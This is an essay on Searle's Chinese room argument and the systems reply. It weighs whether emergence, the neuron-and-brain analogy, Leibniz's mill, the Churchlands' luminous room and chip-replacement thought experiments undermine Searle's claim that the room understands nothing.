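Searle had already discussed machines in his 1980 paper. He wrote that his car and his adding machine understand nothing because "they are not in that line of business." We say that an automatic door knows when to open because of its photoelectric cell, but he took this to be a metaphor. He thought we naturally describe our tools in words that fit ourselves because they are extensions of our purposes. His own understanding of German was partial, he wrote, but the computer had zero understanding of its stories, just as the car understood nothing.

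Searle is right that a car doesn't literally understand anything, and his critics can agree. They claim that a car can do something its parts can't, and a car literally can carry four people to the coast. Searle's remark would answer their analogy only if the car's ability to drive were also a figure of speech.

The remark is more useful against anyone who wants to define understanding as casually as we define cleaning. The computer scientist John McCarthy wrote in 1979 that even a thermostat can be said to have beliefs. Searle replied that the study of the mind begins with the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats don't, so a theory is false if it denies this. He added that beliefs can be strong or weak, nervous or secure, rational or superstitious, and he thought a "hunk of metal on the wall" was not even a candidate for having them.

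Most people would agree with Searle that a thermostat has no beliefs. But his list of what beliefs can be like gives his opponents a way to exclude it too. Someone with a weak belief gives it up sooner than someone with a strong one, and a nervous believer keeps checking. A thermostat only switches the heating on and off. So a person who defines belief by what a system does can require much more than one useful effect, and can reject the thermostat for that reason. Searle would say that a machine might do all these things and still believe nothing, but the thermostat example doesn't help to show that.

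### Would there be suction without us?

Searle had a more interesting reply available in *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995), his book about money, marriage and other social facts. There he distinguishes intrinsic features of the world from observer-relative ones. An object may be made of wood and metal and have a certain mass whatever anyone thinks of it, so those features are intrinsic. The same object is a screwdriver only because people use it as one, made it to be one or regard it as one, so being a screwdriver is observer-relative. Even so, anyone who denied that it is a screwdriver would be mistaken.

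Searle holds that all functions are observer-relative, including natural ones. It is an intrinsic fact that the heart pumps blood, but when we call pumping blood its function, we add that we value survival. If we valued glorifying God with thumping noises above all else, the heart's function would be to thump, and the loudest heart would be the best. Likewise, in a society that kept vacuum cleaners for their noise, a noisier one would be better. God, looking at the world from outside, would see people treating certain objects as cars and screwdrivers, but he would not see any cars or screwdrivers.

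Searle says mental states are different because they are intrinsic features of the creatures that have them. You can be thirsty without anybody else regarding you as thirsty. He made a similar point in 1980, when he wrote that the difference between mental and non-mental things can't be in the eye of the beholder, or a beholder could decide that people have no minds and hurricanes do. So he could object that the vacuum cleaner is the wrong kind of example. Its parts and purpose make it a "cleaner" because we want clean carpets, but wanting a system to understand Chinese couldn't make it understand.

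Searle's rough test for telling the two kinds of feature apart is whether the feature could exist if there had never been any human beings or other sentient creatures. Nobody would have built a vacuum cleaner in such a world, but air would still flow from high pressure to low, as it does in wind. If everyone on Earth died while a vacuum cleaner was running, nobody would regard it as a cleaner any more. It would still move 15 litres of air a second and collect dust until the electricity failed, and none of its parts could collect the dust alone.

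The distinction therefore applies to our reasons for calling the machine a cleaner, but not to the ability that made it a counterexample. Searle's own account of technology supports this. *Screwdriver Philosophy; Searle's analysis of technical functions* (Kroes, 2003) quotes him as saying that "sheer physical features" enable things to function as screwdrivers or cars. Searle contrasts these things with money. A ten-dollar bill can't buy anything if people stop accepting it, whatever it is made of, but a car would still move if everyone forgot what cars were for.

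Kroes thinks that physical features are not enough to make something a screwdriver, since a coin can turn a screw and is still a coin. He is probably right, and the same goes for vacuum cleaners, since an industrial fan with a filter might collect dust without being one. But an argument about parts and wholes doesn't depend on what we call the machine. Searle claims that whether something is an artefact is observer-relative, and *Artefacts and Collective Intentionality* objects that this seems "either false or trivial". The objection fits this case fairly well. Searle's claim is trivial if it means that people built the machine for a purpose, and false if it means that the air moves because they think it does.

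Readers who still distrust examples based on artefacts can consider a leaf instead. In *Social Ontology* (2006), Searle lists photosynthesis among the things that exist independently of observers, along with force, mass and gravitational attraction. A leaf makes sugar from water, carbon dioxide and light, but a single molecule of chlorophyll, the green pigment that absorbs the light, can't. Searle's example of the heart also works, because he calls its pumping intrinsic and no single muscle cell pumps blood around a body. So on Searle's own classification, wholes can have intrinsic abilities that their parts lack, without anyone assigning them a purpose.

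Searle could still say that answering questions in Chinese is more like being a screwdriver than like moving air. Marks on paper pass in and out of the room whatever anyone thinks of them, but they count as answers only because people outside can read them. He later said much the same about computation. If he is right, good answers are not enough to prove either that the system understands Chinese or that it doesn't. A Chinese speaker's letters also count as answers only for people who can read them, but the speaker's understanding doesn't depend on those readers. If the system understands Chinese, Searle's own account of mental states implies that it would do so even if nobody ever collected its answers.

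## A glass of water

Water flowed for billions of years before anybody had a use for it, so nobody can object that it is liquid only because people regard it as liquid. Searle used the example himself in *Minds, Brains and Science* (1984), a book based on his BBC lectures, where he observed that the water in a glass is wet even though you can't pick out a single molecule and call it wet. He thought that a brain can likewise be conscious or in pain even though none of its neurons (nerve cells) is.

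Searle can't consistently believe that a whole never has properties its parts lack, because his own account of the mind depends on a whole that does. Many critics say that he overlooked emergence, in which a whole has properties that its parts don't. They ask why understanding can't emerge from a person, a rulebook and some paper if consciousness can emerge from neurons. Emergence does refute the argument that the system can't understand because the operator doesn't and a whole never has what its parts lack. But emergence by itself gives no reason to think that the system understands.

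Searle's book begins with the puzzle of how a mechanical universe can contain human beings who represent the world to themselves. Rapaport (1988), in *To Think or Not to Think*, a review of the book, pointed out that one can ask the same about a mechanical computer. Searle answered that brain processes cause mental phenomena and that these phenomena are features of the brain. Rapaport asked why a similar answer shouldn't work for computers. He also doubted that "cause" was the right word, because he thought an object's solidity and the lattice of its molecules were more like one event described at two levels. He compared this to an actor such as Olivier bringing Hamlet to life on stage, and thought that computers as well as brains could bring mental phenomena to life. But an actor playing Hamlet only pretends to be a prince, so the comparison leaves open whether a computer would have a mind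 or only act as though it had one.

### How molecules make a liquid

Ice, water and steam consist of the same molecules. Neighbouring molecules attract one another, while heat keeps them moving. In ice, the attraction holds each molecule in a lattice, where it vibrates around a fixed place. In water, the molecules have enough energy to leave their places but not enough to separate, so they stay close together and keep changing neighbours.

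That is enough to explain how a liquid behaves. When you tilt a glass of water, gravity pulls the molecules on the higher side down past the others. No lattice pulls them back to where they were, so the water takes on a new shape. Its volume hardly changes, because the molecules still attract one another. Melting only frees the molecules from their places, whereas boiling has to separate them, and this fits the energies involved. Melting a kilogram of ice takes about 334 kilojoules, and boiling away a kilogram of water takes about 2,300, roughly seven times as much.

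Physicists can even estimate how easily the water flows. A rule that goes back to the nineteenth-century physicist James Clerk Maxwell multiplies two quantities. One is how stiff the liquid would be if its molecules had no time to rearrange themselves, and the other is how long they take to do so. For water these are very roughly a billion pascals and a trillionth of a second:

1,000,000,000 pascals × 0.000000000001 seconds = 0.001 pascal-seconds

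The result is close to the measured viscosity of water at room temperature. If the molecules took ten thousand times as long to rearrange, water would be about as thick as honey. A single molecule has no viscosity, because viscosity is the resistance of layers of liquid to sliding past one another. Yet the way the molecules attract one another and move fully explains why water pours.

### What Searle meant by "emergent"

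In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), Searle set out two senses of emergence. He started with a stone that weighs ten pounds, although none of its molecules does. He called weight and shape "system features", and thought we can calculate them from the parts and their arrangement. (Weight is close to mass, which simply adds up by Wimsatt's tests.) He thought we can't work out solidity, liquidity or transparency without also knowing how the parts act on one another. He called these features causally emergent, and counted consciousness among them.

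In his second, more adventurous sense, a feature is emergent if it can also cause things that the interactions of the parts can't explain. Searle described the naive idea behind this sense as consciousness being "squirted out" by the neurons and then having a life of its own. He accepted the first kind of emergence but rejected the second, saying he couldn't think of a single example of it.

This distinction counts against Searle's remark about the bits of paper, in which he lists the parts of the room but leaves out how they work together. On his account, nobody could tell that water is liquid from a list of its molecules. To rule out understanding in the room, he would have to consider what happens when the operator applies the rules to the marks, and argue that this process can't cause understanding. He later argued that programs have no causal powers of their own, but that claim is about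 programs and doesn't follow from the oddity of the list.

Searle's comparison between consciousness and liquidity is also incomplete. Physics has shown that heat is nothing but the motion of molecules, but Searle thought that even a perfect science of the brain couldn't show that pain is nothing but neurons firing. People once called things hot if they felt hot. When scientists discovered that moving molecules cause this feeling, they redefined heat as the motion and treated the feeling as one of its effects. We could also redefine pain as a pattern of firing neurons, but that would leave out the feeling, which is what interests us about pain.

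If Searle is right about this, what we should expect from an explanation of understanding depends on what interests us about understanding. Someone who hires an interpreter mostly wants to know whether the interpreter will get the meaning across. If we define understanding only by this ability, it could turn out to be much like heat, and any feeling that accompanies it would be a side effect. In his later writing, Searle treats understanding as more like pain. His theory of reduction doesn't settle which to choose, because it makes the choice depend on our interests.

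### What an archangel could work out

Philosophers usually divide emergence differently, by what someone could deduce from knowledge of the parts. In 1925 the British philosopher C. D. Broad imagined an archangel with unlimited mathematical ability who knows everything about the atoms in ammonia. Broad thought the archangel could work out the molecule's structure but could never predict how ammonia smells to us.

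In *Varieties of Emergence*, the philosopher David Chalmers calls a phenomenon strongly emergent if nobody could deduce the truths about it, even in principle, from truths about the lower level. He calls it weakly emergent if those truths are merely unexpected given the principles that govern the lower level. Liquidity is at most weakly emergent, since Broad's archangel could deduce that water pours. In a 2006 paper, Chalmers wrote that consciousness is the one clear case of strong emergence.

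Bedau (1997), in *Weak Emergence*, gave weak emergence a more exact meaning and called it an "innocent form of emergence". According to *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, he counts a state of a whole system as weakly emergent if you can derive it from the system's starting point and rules only by simulating the system. In the Game of Life, for example, each cell in a grid is on or off, and its next state depends only on its current state and those of its eight neighbours. One pattern of five cells keeps changing for 1,103 steps before it settles down, and you find this out by running it.

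The room's answers in Chinese are probably weakly emergent in Bedau's sense. They follow from the question, the rules and whatever is already written on the operator's paper, but if the rulebook is good enough for a real conversation, there is probably no quicker way to find them than to do the operator's work. This kind of emergence is not mysterious, and we can't infer anything from it about whether the system understands the answers.

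Searle and Chalmers draw distinctions that are easy to confuse. Searle asks whether a feature has causal powers that the parts and their interactions can't explain. Chalmers asks whether someone who knew everything about the parts could deduce the facts about the whole. The table applies both questions to three cases. The middle column follows Searle's views.

| Question | Water's liquidity | Consciousness in a brain | The room's Chinese answers |
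|---|---|---|---|
| Do the parts and their interactions cause it? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does it have causal powers that those interactions can't explain? | No | No | No |
| Could someone deduce it from complete knowledge of the parts? | Yes | Apparently not | Yes |

The answer for consciousness is "apparently not" because Searle endorsed an argument by the philosopher Frank Jackson.

Jackson argued that a person who had never felt pain could know all its neurophysiology and still not know what pain was. By Chalmers's definition, this makes consciousness strongly emergent. Searle nevertheless called consciousness emergent in an "utterly harmless" sense (quoted in Robinson, 2023, *Searle and Subjectivity*). This emergence is harmless in that it gives consciousness no mysterious causal powers, but the archangel still couldn't deduce consciousness as he could deduce that water pours.

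### Three claims about the room

Someone who says that emergence answers Searle might be making any of these claims:

1. The operator's failure to understand Chinese doesn't prove that the system fails to understand it.
2. Understanding could emerge from handling symbols by their shapes.
3. Understanding does emerge in the Chinese room.

Water establishes the first claim, just as the vacuum cleaner did, and Searle accepted the general point.

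A reader's comment under *AI prediction case study 3* on the website LessWrong shows how easily people move from this claim to a larger one. The commenter wrote that Searle's argument is wrong because "it fails to account for emergence", and added that although neurons don't understand English, it doesn't follow that a brain made of them doesn't. This is a correct objection to a part-to-whole inference. But a glass of water also has properties that its molecules lack, and it understands nothing. Almost everything around us has emergent properties, and very little of it understands anything, so the third claim needs evidence about the room in particular. A theory of what understanding consists in would provide that evidence if the room satisfied it.

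The second claim lies in between, and how hard it is to defend depends on what "could" means. If "could" means only that nobody has ruled the possibility out, the lack of a good argument against it is enough to support the claim. If it means that there really is a possible way for the world to be in which symbol handling produces understanding, the claim needs its own defence.

### A world where meaning emerges

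Shaffer (2009), in *A Logical Hole in the Chinese Room*, tried to answer Searle with the stronger kind of possibility. He thought that the usual systems replies beg the question by simply asserting that the room or its occupant understands, and he wanted one that asserted neither. His version of Searle's argument first describes the room, with an operator who knows no Chinese and whose answers look like a native speaker's. It then runs:

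1. If the room as described is possible, then syntax is not sufficient for mental content.
2. The room as described is possible.
3. So syntax is not sufficient for mental content.

Mental content here means what a thought is about. Shaffer accepts the second line and attacks the first. He thinks the first contains a hidden step, from the claim that the operator lacks a Chinese speaker's mental states to the claim that syntax in general is insufficient.

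To show that this step can fail, Shaffer describes a possible world that differs from ours in at most one respect: its laws of nature allow meaning to emerge from any sufficiently rich system of syntax. An operator in that world whose system is too simple understands no Chinese, but would understand it if the system were rich enough. So the operator's ignorance in one case doesn't show that syntax can never produce meaning. He adds that the same point applies to whether the room understands, and that the world he describes may be our own.

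Nute (2011), in *A Logical Hole the Chinese Room Avoids*, replied that Shaffer had misread how strong Searle's premise is. Feng (2020), in *On a Modal Version of the Chinese Room Argument*, explains the reply as a difference between "not always" and "never". Saying that syntax is not sufficient for meaning means that there is at least one possible case of syntax without meaning, even if the two go together in other cases. Likewise, striking a match isn't sufficient for fire, because wet matches fail, and lighting a dry match doesn't refute this.

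Nute is right about the word "sufficient". A world where meaning emerges from syntax can't refute the claim that syntax sometimes occurs without meaning. But as Feng points out, correcting Shaffer's reading doesn't show that the premise is true, and Nute gave no further argument for it.

Feng then considers whether Shaffer's argument could be rescued by supposing that, in Shaffer's imagined world, rich syntax necessarily brings meaning with it. A common system of modal logic, the logic of possibility and necessity, has a rule that whatever is possibly necessary is necessary. It would follow that rich syntax brings meaning with it in every possible world, and Searle would be wrong.

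The starting point is now as hard to justify as the conclusion. Shaffer asks readers to assume his world and says it contains no contradiction. Feng compares this with Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Anyone can suppose that the conjecture is true, or that it is false, without noticing a contradiction. But a false mathematical statement is impossible, so supposing the conjecture true doesn't show that it is even possible. Some philosophers have argued for God's existence in the same way, from the premise that it is possible that a perfect being exists necessarily. An atheist can just as easily start from the premise that there is possibly no perfect being.

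So Shaffer doesn't refute Searle's premise, and Nute doesn't establish it. But Searle needs a case in which the right program runs and nothing understands, and he describes one in which the program runs and the operator doesn't understand. He can't solve this problem by pointing out that "not sufficient" is a weak claim, because even a single case of syntax without meaning has to be one where the whole system lacks meaning.

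Shaffer's world would also support strong AI in an odd way. If meaning emerges there only because of a special law of nature, the right program isn't enough by itself. Searle could accept this and keep his conclusion that programs alone are never enough for minds. But most people want to know whether computers could understand Chinese in our world, and they still could if it had such a law.

### "How?"

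Another LessWrong reader replied to the comment about emergence that a computational system "can't be mysteriously emergent". This reader wrote that claiming understanding emerges from a program means claiming that someone can build semantics out of syntax step by step, and ended by asking "How?"

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, asked much the same question about emergence in general in a 2007 essay, *The Futility of Emergence*. He complained that people use the word as though it explained something. If you delete "emergent" from "intelligence is an emergent product of neurons", you get "intelligence is a product of neurons", and you know as much as before. He didn't object to saying that one thing arises from another when a specific mechanism follows. The account of water passes this test, because it works just as well without the word, but "understanding emerges from the room"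 fails, because without the word it means only that the room produces understanding.

This objection damages the third claim but not the first. You can use water as a counterexample without knowing how it becomes liquid, because the water is liquid and its molecules aren't.

The reader who asked "How?" also assumed that if a computer understands anything, the understanding must be weakly emergent, perhaps because every step of the program is in the rulebook. But complete knowledge of the steps might not be enough to deduce that the system understands, just as, on Jackson's argument, complete knowledge of neurons isn't enough to deduce what pain is like. A defender of the systems reply could therefore claim that understanding is strongly emergent in the room. He would then not have to derive it from the steps, but he would need some other reason to believe it was there.

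The case study contains the beginning of a mechanism. One author suggests that humans may also be purely syntactic, but that evolution selected creatures whose mental symbols correspond to things in the world. Suppose an animal has an internal signal that makes it jump back. If the signal goes off when a snake is nearby, the animal is more likely to survive than one whose signal goes off at random. After many generations, it is natural to say that the signal means "snake", although each step inside the animal is only one event causing another.

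This is more informative than the word "emergence" because it explains how a signal comes to be about snakes. But the signal's meaning comes from its history and its connection with snakes as well as from how symbols are handled. The room has no such history, and its symbols correspond to things in the world only because programmers and Chinese speakers arranged them that way. Someone who favors this mechanism must either argue that such second-hand connections are enough or accept that a robot with its own history would be a better candidate than the room.

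### Must emergence make sense to us?

Some philosophers think the problem is more than a missing mechanism. Galen Strawson argued in 2006 that nothing can emerge without some feature of the parts that accounts for it. He accepted that liquidity emerges, because we can see that a collection of molecules which slide past one another just is a liquid. He thought nothing comparable could explain how experience arises from matter that is entirely without experience. Since we do have experiences, he concluded that the basic ingredients of matter must already involve experience of some kind, a view known as panpsychism.

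One could make the same complaint about symbols and meaning. Each rule the operator applies only turns some shapes into other shapes, and it is hard to see how applying more rules could add up to a thought about hamburgers. If emergence has to make sense the way liquidity does, the room seems to fail that requirement.

Strawson's own argument is little help to Searle, however. It concerns experience, and it applies to neurons as much as to paper. If brains can have experiences only because their basic ingredients do, then the basic ingredients of the ink and the rulebook have experiences too, since they are of the same kinds. A panpsychist would still need to explain why those ingredients form a mind in a brain but not in the room.

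Searle rejected the demand. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind*, he answered Thomas Nagel's objection that we can see why molecules moving in a certain way must make water liquid, but not why neurons firing in a certain way must produce pain. Searle replied that scientific explanations don't always show that something had to happen. The law of gravity gives the strength of the attraction between two bodies without showing why they must attract each other. He also suspected that liquidity seems inevitable to us because we find the molecular theory so convincing, and that people in the Middle Ages might not have found it inevitable.

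The point about gravity is persuasive, but the one about the Middle Ages is weaker. A medieval scholar who learned how molecules attract one another and move could work out that water pours, whereas nobody has shown how to work out from a description of neurons that someone is in pain. But if Searle can say that neurons cause consciousness without our seeing why they must, his critics can say that the right program causes understanding without our seeing why it must. He can't object to the systems reply merely because it leaves that connection unexplained.

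Searle knew he had no mechanism to offer. In his 2000 essay *Consciousness*, he listed as an open question how the firing of neurons can bring about subjective states. He began *Theory of Mind and Darwin's Legacy* (2014) by admitting that "we do not have an adequate theory of consciousness." McGinn calls Searle's theory "at best a place-holder for a theory". He thinks the comparison with liquidity is "exactly wrong", because neurons are like molecules that won't slide over one another.

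Searle answered that we can know that something happens without knowing how. Closer To Truth's *Searle's Biological Naturalism* quotes him as saying that our ignorance of the details casts no doubt on the fact that brain processes cause consciousness, for which he thought the evidence was overwhelming. That seems right. Anaesthetics make you lose consciousness by acting on your brain, and doctors relied on this long before anyone could explain it. People also knew that water was liquid long before they knew about molecules.

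Nobody has comparable evidence that a person following a rulebook produces a mind that understands Chinese, so the two sides are not in the same position, even though neither has a mechanism. But as with Block's nation of China, this lack of evidence is only a reason to be unsure, and Searle was sure that the room understands nothing. To justify his certainty, he needed to name something that brains have and the room lacks, and he named the brain's power to cause mental states.

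## A body and its brain cells

Everyone in this dispute agrees that people who grew up speaking Chinese understand Chinese. A human brain has about 100 billion neurons, but none of them understands any language. In Searle's gymnasium, none of the players understands Chinese. Churchland and Churchland (1990) replied in *Could a Machine Think?* that "no neuron in my brain understands English, although my whole brain does."

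A person and their brain cells are a better counterexample than the vacuum cleaner because they concern understanding itself, so a defender of Searle can no longer reply that cleaning and understanding are different sorts of ability. If a whole could not understand anything unless one of its parts did, no human being would understand anything, since no brain cell does.

In *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, Searle (1990) stated a version of the systems reply that likens the operator to a single neuron, which contributes to the whole system's understanding but understands nothing itself. He did not mention the neuron again in his answer. He wrote that shuffling symbols gives the room no more access to their meanings than it gives the operator, and then imagined the operator memorising everything.

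Searle could have replied that one neuron does a tiny share of a brain's work, whereas the operator does all the active work in the room, so if anything in there understood Chinese, you might expect it to be him. But in a 1980 commentary on Searle's paper, Haugeland had already described a case without this difference. He imagined a Chinese speaker whose neurons have a thin coating that stops them from firing. A demon who knows only English stimulates them as if they had fired normally. Searle accepted that she would still understand Chinese. He objected only to the claim that her neurons had lost the right causal powers, and said they just needed some help. So by his own account, a single agent can do the work of keeping a brain going without understanding what its owner understands.

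### A walk through the mill

Gottfried Leibniz (1646–1716) had a similar thought about machines. In section 17 of his *Monadology*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he imagines a machine that thinks and feels, then enlarges it until a visitor can walk in as though into a mill. The visitor finds "only parts which work one upon another", and nothing that would explain a perception. Leibniz concluded that we must look for perception in a simple substance, meaning something without parts, and not in a machine.

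We can imagine the same walk through a brain enlarged 500,000 times. The body of a typical neuron would be about the size of a house, and the whole brain would be roughly 75 kilometres long. A visitor could spend years inside without finding a thought about hamburgers. At best, they would see squirts of neurotransmitters, the chemicals that carry signals between neurons. If failing to find understanding among the parts proved that a machine had none, it would prove the same about the brain's owner.

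Leibniz could accept that result because he didn't think matter could perceive anything, but Searle couldn't, since he held that brains cause minds. Leibniz wrote that the parts don't *explain* perception, which is a weaker claim than that the machine has no perceptions. The weaker claim may be true, but it applies to neurons as well as to millwheels, so it doesn't distinguish a brain from a Chinese room.

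The philosopher David Cole went further in 1984 and asked what the parts would think. He imagined that each of his neurons was conscious and knew exactly what was happening to it, including when its neighbours released neurotransmitters onto it. The neurons would find it implausible that this activity produced somebody who understood English. Even if they thought only in Chinese, Cole would still speak English and know no Chinese. He concluded that we shouldn't trust the intuitions of whoever or whatever carries out the steps.

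The operator is in the same position as one of these neurons, so his disbelief is no better as evidence than theirs. But Cole's story doesn't show that anything in the room understands Chinese, because it starts with a brain we already know belongs to an English speaker.

In Terry Bisson's short story *They're Made Out of Meat*, aliens discover that human heads contain meat and can't believe that meat thinks. Pinker used the story against Searle, since the aliens' intuitions are plainly unreliable and ours may be too. Like Searle in his remark about bits of paper, the aliens support their disbelief only by naming a material and finding it ridiculous that it could think.

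### Forces in a dark room

Paul and Patricia Churchland's story about a man with a magnet does more than warn against trusting disbelief. They built it to match Searle's argument from syntax line by line. Slightly reworded, it runs:

1. Electricity and magnetism are forces.
2. The essential property of light is luminance.
3. Forces by themselves neither constitute luminance nor suffice for it.
4. So electricity and magnetism neither constitute light nor suffice for it.

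Churchland and Churchland imagine a critic putting this argument to Maxwell soon after 1864, when he suggested that light consists of electromagnetic waves. The critic's evidence for the third line is that the man's room stays dark while he pumps the magnet. But the man pumps too slowly by a factor of about 10^15. At one stroke a second, each wave would be about 300,000 kilometres long, whereas visible light waves are shorter than a thousandth of a millimetre.

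Maxwell could answer that the room really is full of luminance, only too feeble for human eyes. His audience would laugh at him, but he would be right. The Churchlands think that Searle's premise about syntax is in the same position as the third line. It may be true, but he can't claim to know it just because a room looks "semantically dark". They also complain that the premise already carries 90 percent of the weight of his conclusion. They agree with him that the room doesn't understand Chinese, but they think this is because it works step by step.

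Searle replied that the two cases aren't alike. Physicists explain light by what electromagnetic radiation causes, but symbols as such have no physical powers beyond causing the next step of a running program. If the Churchlands mean the program as an abstract pattern, he argued, it can't cause anything, so it isn't like radiation. If they mean the physical computer, it might conceivably give off consciousness, as his own computers gave off heat and a humming noise. But then the hardware would be responsible, and according to strong AI the hardware doesn't matter.

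This argument works against anyone who thinks that an abstract program understands Chinese. But defenders of the systems reply attribute understanding to an operator, a book and some paper, which are physical things that act on one another in a particular pattern. Understanding could depend on that pattern and not on the material. Searle's dilemma leaves out this possibility, which his critics think is true.

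Searle also asked which meaning the symbols were supposed to have. The operator might get bored and treat them as moves in a chess game, while someone at the window reads them as predictions about the stock market. He took this to show that the symbols have no meaning of their own. But an ingenious observer could also read the firing of a Chinese speaker's neurons as a chess game while the speaker is thinking about her dinner. That wouldn't show that her thoughts are about nothing, so extra interpretations can't by themselves show that the system understands nothing.

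According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Chalmers parodied the argument from syntax in 1996. In his version, recipes are syntactic, syntax isn't sufficient for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe isn't sufficient for making a cake. The parody's point is that cooks follow recipes with real ingredients. But Searle can use the example too, because a cook who follows the recipe with sand and glue won't get a cake. Searle thought that paper and water were likewise the wrong materials for a mind.

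### A brain made of water pipes

In 1980 some of Searle's critics suggested a different program that copies the firing of every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle answered by imagining an operator with a huge set of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse, the junction where one neuron signals to another. When Chinese symbols arrive, the operator looks up which valves to turn. After all the right "firings", the Chinese answer comes out at the end of the pipes.

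Searle asked where the understanding was in this system. He thought the program copied "the wrong things about the brain" because it reproduced the formal pattern of the neuron firings but not the brain's causal properties, especially its power to produce mental states. He compared the pattern to a shadow cast by the real process.

Searle has a consistent answer to the neuron example. Neurons don't understand English individually, but together they have the power to produce understanding, which pipes lack. The difference between a brain and the pipes then has nothing to do with parts and wholes. But if this is his reason for denying that the pipes understand Chinese, the operator's ignorance no longer supports that conclusion. The encyclopedia notes that the operator of the valves merely helps the process along, so we rely instead on the intuition that waterworks don't understand, the same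 intuition Leibniz had about the mill.

Searle wrote that the example of the water pipes shows that the formal properties aren't enough for the causal ones. It shows this only if the pipes don't understand Chinese, which is the point in dispute. In his 1980 response to the commentaries, he called it "evident" that water pipes and toilet paper lack the brain's powers. He said this was an empirical claim but didn't describe any observation that would test it.

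In 1990, Searle offered better evidence by pointing to how specific the brain's chemistry is. Some kinds of thirst, for example, come from certain neurons firing in the hypothalamus, a small region deep in the brain, in response to a substance called angiotensin II. A set of pipes has no such chemistry. The evidence shows that our thirst depends on particular chemicals, but not whether they matter because of what they are or because of the signals they start, since the two always occur together in a living brain.

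Searle held that an artificial brain must have causal powers at least equivalent to those of a real one, just as an electric engine must have at least the power output of a petrol engine to drive a car as fast, however it works inside. Engineers can measure an engine's output on a test bench before it goes in a car, but Searle gave no way to measure the brain's relevant powers except by finding out whether a mind results. In the abstract of his 1980 paper, he called this requirement a trivial consequence of the fact that brains produce minds. The requirement may well be true, but it leaves open whether the pipes meet it.

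Churchland and Churchland asked which of the brain's powers an artificial mind would need. They argued that it wouldn't need all of them, such as the power to smell bad when rotting, just as an aeroplane doesn't need to lay eggs. They described an artificial retina and an artificial cochlea (the part of the inner ear that turns sound into nerve signals) built by Carver Mead's group at the California Institute of Technology. These chips contained no brain chemicals, but they responded to real light and sound in real time, and their output closely resembled that of the animal organs. The Churchlands admitted that the retina didn't see anything, since it had no brain to send its signals to. The chips therefore show that some functions of nerve tissue don't require its chemistry, but they leave open whether understanding does.

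Searle never said that only living things could think. He thought Martians might have minds even though their brains were made of different stuff, and he compared the question of which materials can produce a mind to the question of whether something other than chlorophyll could carry out photosynthesis. According to *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), Lerchner also allows, in a recent argument, that a non-biological system could in principle meet the physical conditions for consciousness. Some of Searle's successors are stricter. *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI* (2026) describes growing support for biological naturalism, here the view that consciousness occurs only in the right kind of biological system.

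Attributing understanding to biology narrows the search but doesn't identify which biological process produces understanding. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) makes this point for Searle's opponents. It accepts that following rules isn't enough for understanding, but argues that if a whole room had the same causal organisation as something that does understand, anyone who denied that the room understood "would need to say what further structure is missing". That seems a fair demand to make of Searle, who was certain that the room didn't understand.

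### Replacing the neurons with chips

In 1980, the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn tried to show that Searle's view is odd. He imagined surgeons replacing your brain cells one by one with computer chips, each responding to its inputs exactly as the old cell did. He thought that if Searle were right, you would probably keep speaking just as you do now but would eventually stop meaning anything by what you said.

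Searle protested that he had said no such thing. He had no proof that chips couldn't produce a mind, and he thought that doctors might one day find out by repairing a damaged brain with silicon. He denied only that running the right program would guarantee that the chips produced one. That is a reasonable position, but the experiment would be hard to interpret, because the patient would say that everything was fine whether or not it was.

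Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, turned the story into an argument about experience. He began with the intuition about pipes, and observed that it seems just as strange that 100 billion neurons should produce consciousness, "and yet it happens." To get past these conflicting intuitions, he imagined a man at a basketball game, enjoying the bright red and yellow uniforms, and a robot with the same organisation in silicon. Organisation here means the pattern in which the parts affect one another, described in enough detail to determine everything the system would do. He then supposed that the robot experiences nothing. A long series of cases connects the man to the robot, each with slightly more silicon than the last, and everyone in the series says that the uniforms are bright red. The table lists what might happen to the experience along the way.

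| As chips replace neurons, the experience ... | Main difficulty |
|---|---|
| stays as vivid as before. | The robot at the end of the series must then be conscious too. |
| vanishes all at once. | One neuron in 100 billion makes all the difference. |
| fades, and the person doesn't notice. | A rational person is wrong about nearly everything he experiences. |
| fades, and the person notices but can't say so. | Nothing has changed in the brain's signals that could amount to noticing. |
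| reaches a stage where there is no fact about whether it exists. | It is hard to grasp what being at that stage would involve. |

Chalmers accepts the first outcome. Sudden disappearance would need a break in the laws of nature unlike any we know. With unnoticed fading, a man halfway along the series would see a tepid pink and sincerely call it bright red, although nothing is wrong with his reasoning. Chalmers claims only that we have good reason to think this doesn't happen, not that it is contradictory.

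Searle took the fourth outcome seriously in *The Rediscovery of the Mind*. He imagined a patient who finds that he is going blind as chips take over his visual cortex. The patient wants to cry out, but hears his own voice calmly reporting a red object in front of him. It is hard to see how this could happen in a brain. The chips send the remaining neurons exactly the signals they would have received anyway, so those neurons behave as before. The patient would have to be horrified without any of the changes in signals that normally accompany horror. Searle thought that the brain causes every mental state, so he would have to explain what causes the patient's horror.

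Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, gives Searle's side a better reply, which corresponds to the last outcome in the table. Suppose a vivid experience of the game is a certain pattern of *brain* activity, just as water is the liquid form of H2O and no other molecule. The pattern stays the same throughout the series, so it never becomes the pattern for seeing pink. But it gradually becomes less clear that the thing with the pattern is a brain. "Brain" is a vague word, like "heap", and no single chip turns a brain into something else. So in the middle of the series, there is no fact about whether the man has his original vivid experience, and he definitely has no other.

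Mogensen admits that this depends on controversial assumptions, including that conscious activity involves large parts of the brain working together as one pattern. It also shows only that someone who believes consciousness requires biology can keep that belief. Mogensen also mentions a weakness in Chalmers's argument that Block pointed out in 2023. Chalmers says that nothing is wrong with the man in the middle because he functions just as the original man did. But someone who thinks chips impair consciousness will say that the man's ability to observe his own experience has broken down.

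The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case in which a patient's failing neurons are replaced with artificial ones that the operator controls by radio from Searle's room. When a replacement receives a signal, a light comes on in the room. The operator then works valves and switches according to a program, and the replacement releases its chemicals into the patient's brain. He takes over more neurons as the disease advances. The patient keeps talking, but the operator doesn't know what the patient is talking about.

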